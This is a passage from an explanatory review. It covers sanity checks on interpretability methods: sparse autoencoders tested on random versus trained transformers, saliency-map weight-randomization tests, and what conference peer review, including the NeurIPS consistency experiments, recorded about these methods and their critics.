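Heap and colleagues looked for a difference that the label score had missed by measuring how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. Their measure was entropy, which Hedström and colleagues had applied to the values in a saliency map. Heap and colleagues computed it from the share of the feature's activity that falls on each token in the snippets where the feature is most active. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to one token and 3 for a feature that responds equally to eight.

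This entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but it stayed lower in the random networks and did not rise in the same way. Heap and colleagues show a feature from layer 12 of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model whose top examples all contain the word "trainers", used for people at a tennis club, medical simulators and running shoes. A feature from layer 20 of a re-randomized model responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", in a company's name and in "Tony Stark". Its label describes people or entities with authority, so even a very simple feature can get a bad description.

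High entropy is a useful sign of quality only when combined with a high label score, because the noise control had high entropy throughout. On the largest model, Heap and colleagues found features with this combination only in the trained version. They call the analysis preliminary, and a feature could respond to many tokens in a describable way without being important to the network's output.

### What a random network preserves

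There is a reasonable reply to these results, which Heap and colleagues raise themselves. A random network still computes something, and an autoencoder may describe that correctly. Suppose the input is a sum of a few items, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the items' directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The random layer changes the directions, but the same few entries of z are active. If one of them stands for the word "trainers", an autoencoder can find a "trainers" direction after the layer as well as before it. In the noise control, "trainers" has no constant direction to begin with. Zhang and Bowman had seen something similar to the random-layer result in LSTMs, where a probe identified neighbouring words better from the vectors of untrained encoders than from those of trained ones.

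Random networks may also create some of this structure. In a toy experiment, Heap and colleagues passed inputs built from sparse items and inputs of Gaussian noise through a small random network. Autoencoders needed far fewer active features for the sparse inputs than for the noise, but the difference was much smaller for the network's outputs. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

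The reply defends the autoencoder well, but the label score is still not evidence of learning, because a faithful description of a random network can score as high as a description of a trained one.

In chess, by contrast, Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because language is naturally sparse. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare and carries its own meaning, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork may not be sparse in the same way. The difference may also come partly from the measure, because researchers can check a chess feature against the board, for example against whether a knight stands on f3, instead of asking a language model whether a description fits.

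### Freezing half of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder and left the language model as trained. They compared full training with three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. Only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder has random weights, so it largely fixes in advance what activates each feature. The thresholds and the decoder learn.
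- The soft-frozen decoder may change its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They trained all the autoencoders on 500 million tokens, mainly using layer 12 of the language model Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features. The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders, which allow a fixed average number of active features, here 160. Explained variance is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation.

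| | Explained variance | Probing, best single feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing test picks the feature that best predicts a property such as sentiment, and random guessing scores 0.5. The causal editing test measures whether an edit can change one fact without changing others. For example, the edited model should place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

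The label score here is the share of correct guesses about whether a snippet activates the feature. It was 0.90 with full training and 0.88 with the soft-frozen decoder. With the frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of the features scored above 0.7.

No single baseline in Korznikov and colleagues' paper did well on every test, so their conclusion that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders is too strong. Their abstract reports the best baseline for each test. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which did badly at editing, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse at probing. Across two models, three layers and two types of autoencoder, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each setting had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons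 don't show that the methods are equal.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point r can have the form

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. It can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any feature that training favours. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any starting point is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out close alignment with an arbitrary feature, but leaves room for a good deal of learning. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which leaves at most 0.31 for u, explained variance fell to 0.691 and editing to 0.681.

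The frozen decoder is a stricter baseline, but its encoder still learns when each feature should be active, and the label and probing scores depend only on that. The frozen encoder is a better test of those scores, and its labels did considerably worse. Its probing score of 0.638 is still well above guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

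The editing scores are hard to interpret outside layer 12. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave all the other facts alone. On layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained autoencoder scored only 0.527, so a baseline could come close to it without changing anything. One frozen-decoder baseline scored 0.485 there, even though it explained none of the variance and probed at chance level.

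### Dictionaries with a known answer

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of autoencoder on these activations, each with the correct number of features, and counted a known direction as found if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

When all the directions were equally common, the TopK sparse autoencoder found 99.9 percent of them. The other three types explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, found three out of 3,200. Different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations.

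In a more realistic version, some directions were active about once in 16 samples and others once in 300,000. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK found 43 percent of the directions and the others found only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones. Missing a rare direction hardly affects the average error. This comparison is the paper's strongest result because the autoencoders had equal reconstruction scores and the true directions were known. The directions were active independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text, but TopK also did best on a separate benchmark with correlated features. On real activations, TopK's frozen baselines also performed nearly as well as its fully trained autoencoders, so its success on artificial data may not carry over.

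### The method or the score

The failure that Heap and colleagues found lies mainly in the score used to evaluate sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders produced different features for trained and random networks, but averaging the label scores hid the difference. With Guided Backpropagation, the method was at fault, because it produced similar maps after the later layers were randomized. Heap and colleagues first circulated their paper as "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". They changed the title for ICLR 2026 to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which attributes the failure to the metrics.

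Korznikov and colleagues, whose paper the ICML 2026 website lists as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, also present their work as a critique of how autoencoders are evaluated, not of autoencoders themselves. But their results on artificial data are evidence against the method, since three of the four types of autoencoder failed to find directions that the data contained. The frozen baselines alone can't show this, because the underlying language model was fully trained and even a crude dictionary can pick up some of what it learned.

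In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests from which Korznikov and colleagues took their probing and editing scores. Two of its other measures failed badly enough that he advises against using them, and the rest were noisier and worse at telling autoencoders apart than researchers had assumed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni et al. (2025) tested practical uses, such as finding spurious correlations and spotting poor data, and got similar results with simple methods that use no autoencoder. This comparison matters more than a label score to someone deciding whether to use an autoencoder, because it measures whether the features help with the task. Kantamneni et al. do not rule out that autoencoders help with other tasks.

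## What peer review recorded about these methods and their critics

Bricken and colleagues published their random-network control for sparse autoencoders online, without conference review. Most saliency methods and probing studies went through review, so we can compare each one's venue with the results of later tests.

### Venues and verdicts

The table covers the eleven papers that introduced the saliency methods and three early probing studies. The verdict for most of the saliency methods is about whether the map depends on what the network has learned, especially in its later layers.

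| Method or study | Venue and track | Evidence besides example pictures | Later verdict | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | ICLR 2014, workshop | Object localization | Passes the weight test | Yes, noise may explain the pass |
| DeconvNet | ECCV 2014, main track | Covering parts of images; a better network design | Fails, map hardly changes with the class | Hardly |
| Guided Backpropagation | ICLR 2015, workshop | None | Fails, ignores the later layers | Yes, by Yona and Greenfeld and by Binder and colleagues |
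| LRP | *PLoS ONE*, 2015, journal | Pixel flipping, with the z-rule only | z-rule passes, αβ-rule fails at its usual settings | Yes, by Binder and colleagues |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition | *Pattern Recognition*, 2017, journal | Formal properties | Fails | Yes, the defence of LRP covers the same rule |
| Excitation Backprop | ECCV 2016, main track | Object and phrase localization | Fails | Partly, the contrastive version responds to the class |
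| Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM | ICCV 2017, main track | Localization, user studies, occlusion | Grad-CAM passes, Guided Grad-CAM fails | Partly, a coarse grid may help Grad-CAM in other tests |
| Integrated Gradients | ICML 2017, main track | Axioms | Passes with signs, fails without | Yes, by Sundararajan and Taly |
| DeepLIFT | ICML 2017, main track | Pixel removal, simulated DNA | Passes | Partly, unsigned maps may keep the image's outline |
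| SmoothGrad | ICML 2017, workshop | None | Worse than random in ROAR unless squared | Partly, the signs may explain the result |
| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | ICLR 2018, main track | Signal quality, patch removal | Fail | Partly, no proof for PatternAttribution |
| Alain and Bengio's linear probes | ICLR 2017, workshop | Untrained network on MNIST | Main claim stands | Hardly |
| Adi and colleagues' sentence probes | ICLR 2017, main track | Probes without the sentence vector | Word-order result holds up, but no untrained baseline | Not directly |
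| Conneau and colleagues' ten tasks | ACL 2018 | Untrained encoder | In doubt, because the untrained encoder scored well | Yes, over what a probe's success means |

Main-track papers did not clearly do better than workshop papers. Of the six saliency papers in main conference tracks, two introduced a method that passes (Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT), three introduced methods that fail, and one introduced Integrated Gradients, which passes only if one keeps the signs. Among the three workshop methods, the gradient passes, Guided Backpropagation fails, and SmoothGrad has no clear verdict of its own. There are too few papers to show a moderate difference between the tracks, since changing the verdict on one workshop method moves the share of workshop methods that pass by 33 percentage points.

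For the early probes, the workshop paper by Alain and Bengio was more careful about controls than the main-track paper by Adi and colleagues.

The kind of evidence in a paper may be a better guide than its venue to whether its method passes the sanity checks. Five of the saliency papers measured how the network's response changed when the authors covered or removed part of an image, and three of these five introduced a method or rule that passes (LRP's z-rule, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT). Of the methods in the other six papers, only the gradient passes outright. This pattern could easily be chance, and PatternAttribution fails even though its paper included a patch-removal test.

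The table does not show whether accepted methods are more likely to be faithful than rejected ones. Suppose that 40 percent of accepted methods pass the weight test. Acceptance is quite a good guide to the result if only 10 percent of rejected methods pass, but no guide if 40 percent do. The share for rejected methods is unknown because critics have mostly tested published methods that many people use.

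The share of accepted methods that failed is also uncertain, because the methods in the table became famous and most accepted methods did not. People liked Guided Backpropagation for its clean maps, but the rule that cleans them up also makes them insensitive to the class. Failing methods may therefore have been more likely to become famous, in which case the table would overstate the share of accepted methods that failed.

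### Three reviews of the critique

In 2018, NeurIPS accepted the sanity-check paper by Adebayo and colleagues as a spotlight, a distinction given to a small share of accepted papers. The conference also posted the three anonymous reviews. One reviewer gave the paper a 7, another called it "marginally below acceptance", and the third raised their score to 8 after reading the authors' reply.

All three reviewers liked the basic idea. Reviewer 2 considered the tests easy to implement and a valid check of two conditions every explanation method should meet. Reviewer 3 noted that researchers had often randomized weights or training labels before, and that the contribution was to use this to check saliency maps. So reviewers were already familiar with these randomizations while the method papers were under review.

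Reviewer 1 came close to finding the bug that Sixt and colleagues reported two years later. The reviewer thought Adebayo and colleagues had described Guided Backpropagation incorrectly, and asked, "Was the implementation correct?" The reviewer also noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the Guided Backpropagation maps. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, so it must be zero wherever the Grad-CAM map is zero. In one figure, the Grad-CAM map was zero in the top left corner, but the Guided Grad-CAM map was not.

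These observations may concern a different bug from the one Sixt and colleagues found, but they involve the same two methods, and checking the code would have been the right response. Reviewer 1 listed the observations among weaknesses that did not "stand out as major". No reviewer objected to the more suspicious result, that Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same after every layer had been randomized, and the published paper still contained the bug.

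Reviewer 1 also asked what would happen if the authors randomized the layers in the other direction, from the input up. With correct code, Guided Backpropagation maps would have changed as soon as the first filters did, and the authors would have had to narrow their claim. Hedström and colleagues used this order in their 2024 smooth test.

Several later objections to the paper already appear in its reviews. Reviewer 3 argued that methods which multiply by the input treat zero as special, which makes some sense for the black background of a digit but not for photographs. Sundararajan and Taly raised a related point about black pixels in the same year. Reviewer 3 also doubted that edges in the map of a one-layer network were a failure, because such a network does little more than detect edges and pool the results. The reviewer also asked whether the new tests agreed with tests that mask the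 salient regions. When Binder and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2022, the two kinds of test gave conflicting rankings.

Another doubt concerned the shuffled labels. To memorize them, a network has to tell individual images apart, and the features it uses for this may be the same ones it would use to classify the images correctly. If so, even a faithful map might not change much. Reviewer 3 still wanted a fuller discussion of this after the authors' reply.

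The reviewers missed the objection that later most weakened the positive verdicts, Binder and colleagues' point that the similarity scores favor noisy maps. Reviewer 1 described the gradient and Grad-CAM maps after randomization as "appropriately noisy" and took the noise as a sign that the methods had passed.

Reviewer 2 judged the paper on other grounds. This reviewer wanted measurements, such as a correlation between the maps and the edges in the image, instead of visual comparisons, and complained that the discussion section presented new experiments without interpreting the earlier ones. Reviewer 3 asked for more methods, including PatternNet, and a recommendation of which to use. The authors added methods and some ImageNet results, and Reviewer 3 raised the score partly because of this, but the faulty experiment remained in the paper.

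### The critiques at ICLR 2018

Two other critiques were circulating in late 2017. The input-shift paper reported that adding a constant to every pixel changed the maps, and the fragility paper reported the same for invisible changes to the image. Neither appears in ML Anthology's *ICLR 2018*, which lists 337 papers the conference accepted. The list does include *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, which introduced PatternNet and PatternAttribution.

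Ghorbani and colleagues submitted the fragility paper to ICLR 2018. An early version also seems to have appeared at a 2017 workshop on machine learning and security. The final version came out in the 2019 proceedings of AAAI, a large general AI conference, about a year after it would have appeared at ICLR.

Google's publication page lists the input-shift paper by Kindermans and colleagues as a workshop paper at NIPS 2017 (now NeurIPS). Some bibliographic sites label it "ICLR 2018", but that label can come from a submission alone, so it does not prove acceptance.

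A paper missing from the list was not necessarily rejected, either. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2018 Venue Overview* counts 1,013 submissions. The conference accepted 337, rejected 496 and moved 90 to its workshop track, while authors withdrew 60. Two thirds of submissions did not make the list. If ICLR had chosen the accepted papers at random, any two given submissions would both have been left out about 45 percent of the time.

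Kindermans, Schütt, Alber, Erhan, Kim and Dähne worked on both the input-shift paper and the PatternNet paper. The PatternNet paper's ICLR abstract criticizes three established methods and then offers two new ones, while the input-shift paper offers only criticism. Reviewers may have found it easier to accept a critique that came with a replacement, but two papers are too few to establish this. A reviewer could also fairly have objected to the input-shift paper because many of the failures it reports depend on the baseline or on how the user prepares the data.

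In 2018, ICLR accepted papers that criticized established methods, including the PatternNet paper and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, which compared several of these methods. Both new methods in the PatternNet paper later failed the weight test, so the criticism held up better than the new methods did.

### Two committees for one paper

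How much a decision at one of these conferences depends on the choice of reviewers is known from two large experiments. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first, which they ran as program chairs of NeurIPS 2014. They divided the reviewers at random into two committees and sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to both. Four papers dropped out. The decisions on the other 166 were as follows:

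| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9 percent. (Cortes and Lawrence print 25.0 percent.)

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They duplicated 10 percent of the submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers and area chair, without telling them about the other copy. When the first reviews went out to authors, 882 of the duplicated papers were still under consideration.

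If two committees each accepted papers at random with probability p, they would disagree on a fraction 2p(1 − p) of them. In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7 percent of the duplicated papers, so random acceptance at that rate would produce disagreement on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 0.351, or 35.1 percent, of them.

| Percent | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Split decisions | 25.9 | 23.0 |
| Split decisions expected from random committees | 37.5 | 35.1 |
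| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49 | 51 |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18 | 15 |

In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had a 49 percent chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15 percent for a paper that the first rejected, so acceptance does predict other reviewers' judgments. But about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had repeated its review. For 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions, each unanimously.

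The committees agreed even less about which papers deserved a talk or a spotlight. One recommended 29 of the duplicated papers and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The spotlight for the paper by Adebayo and colleagues is therefore weak evidence that a second committee would also have given it one.

A committee can miss a flaw that other reviewers consider fatal, but most of the 203 split decisions apparently came from differences in judgement. The chairs planned to accept a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that the conference rejected four papers for such flaws after one committee had accepted them, one as a spotlight. The committees disagreed about whether the flaws in two other papers were fatal, and the conference accepted both with conditions.

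Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency in 2014 to the scores. They modelled the score that reviewer j gave to paper i as

y_ij = f_i + b_j + ε_ij

where f_i is the part on which all reviewers of the paper agree, b_j is the reviewer's general strictness or leniency, and ε_ij is the reviewer's personal opinion of this paper. The estimated variances were 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for ε. Once one corrects for strictness, about half of the variation in scores is personal opinion. The model predicts a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50 between the scores of two reviewers of the same paper, and the average scores of the two committees had a correlation of 0.55.

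Cortes and Lawrence also counted citations to the conference's submissions seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.051, with a standard error of 0.049, so it could well be zero. Scores and citations did correlate for 680 rejected papers that they traced to later publication. They conclude that the 2014 reviewers were good at recognizing weak papers but poor at recognizing strong ones.

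That conclusion is plausible, but part of the contrast may arise because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation harder to see. Citations are also a poor measure of whether a paper is right in this case, because papers that show Guided Backpropagation to be unfaithful also cite it.

*The Review Lottery* (2026) extends these estimates to ICLR from 2017 to 2025, the period when ICLR reviewed the sentence probes of Adi and colleagues and PatternNet. It simulates pairs of committees from review data and checks how often they disagree against the two NeurIPS rates.

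These figures measure whether reviewers agree with one another, not whether they are right. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the length of the reference list, and so agree perfectly but choose badly. Similarly, if every reviewer in 2015 had assumed that a sharp saliency map was faithful, a second committee would have made the same mistake as the first.

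### Changes in habits after 2018

There are some signs that reviewers and authors took up the checks. An anonymous reviewer's request led Sixt and colleagues to study modified backpropagation, and their paper exposing the failures was published at ICML in 2020.

Researchers proposing new methods began to report the weight test themselves. The abstract of *Score-CAM* (2019), a gradient-free relative of Grad-CAM, lists passing the sanity check among the method's merits. That is an improvement on the years when nobody made the comparison, but it can turn a minimum requirement into a selling point. Reviewer 1 of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues had foreseen this, and suggested naming the test so that other researchers could optimize for it. The reviewer added that this would not take the field much further, because the test can identify only bad explanations.

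The checks did not settle which methods people use. In 2021, three years after the first weight tests, *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* still described Guided Backpropagation's maps as sharper than the gradient's. Binder and colleagues continued to defend LRP. The applied papers that *Explaining AI-Image Detection* criticized in 2026 still relied on a few printed maps, which cannot show whether a method ignores the later layers.

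These examples don't show how many people still use the methods, and some continued use is reasonable. A researcher who wants to know which local textures activate a network's early filters may learn something from a Guided Backpropagation map, and LRP users can choose the z-rule, which passes. Continued use is worrying when someone relies on a failing method to explain why a network preferred one class to another.

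### Three readings of the record

One can read this history as a failure of review. Main-track papers claimed to explain what a classifier had relied on, and reviewers judge technical soundness, among other things. Yet none of the eleven saliency papers compared a trained network with an untrained one. Randomizing weights was a familiar technique, so reviewers could have asked for this comparison, which takes little effort. The survey by Nauta and colleagues found that evidence was also thin for less famous methods.

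Two essays support part of this reading. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticize papers for presenting speculation as explanation, and list a thin pool of reviewers among the likely causes. In *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) use saliency methods as a case study of researchers relying too much on intuition without enough testing. Both essays criticize research practice in general, so blaming the reviewers of these particular papers is an inference from them.

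The charge against reviewers looks stronger in hindsight than it was. A reviewer in 2014 would have had to invent both the standard for a faithful explanation and the test for it. Jacovi and Goldberg were still separating faithfulness from plausibility in 2020 because papers on explanation kept confusing the two.

A more favourable reading, also an inference, is that acceptance opens a claim to discussion, and that this discussion found the errors. Conferences published the critiques as well as the methods. ECCV published the paper by Mahendran and Vedaldi in 2016, the same year as Excitation Backprop. ICML published the theory by Nie and colleagues in 2018, and NeurIPS gave a spotlight to Adebayo and colleagues a few months later. The control tasks of Hewitt and Liang appeared at EMNLP in 2019. In 2023, CVPR published the paper by Binder and colleagues, which objected to the critiques.

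The correction was slow, however. Four years passed between Guided Backpropagation and the NeurIPS paper that made its failure widely known, and in the meantime other people built the method into their own systems. Progress was also uneven, as the fragility paper's delay shows. Researchers repeating an experiment, with no reviewer involved, established that the best-known critique contained a bug. The favourable reading explains how the field corrected itself, but the correction came too late for anyone deciding in 2016 whether to trust a published method.

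The third reading is that reviewers judged novelty and usefulness and never set out to certify faithfulness. This fits the workshop paper by Springenberg and colleagues, which was mainly about network design, and it fits Zeiler and Fergus, whose pictures helped them build a better classifier. It also fits the one set of reviews quoted above, in which Reviewer 1 gave the paper a 7 "because of novelty and potential impact" while doubting that some of its maps were correct. Cortes and Lawrence describe reviewers as judging subjective qualities such as novelty alongside more objective ones such as rigour, and they advise the community to give less weight to publication at top conferences when assessing individual researchers. They were not writing about saliency methods, so applying their point to these papers is again an inference.

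This reading best explains the method papers, but the reviewers still bear some responsibility. Reviewer 1 checked whether the maps could be right and found a contradiction by comparing two pictures in the same figure, so reviewers can test some claims from the manuscript alone. To test the claim that a map reflects what a network has learned, they would have needed a comparison that the authors had not run, but they could have asked for it.
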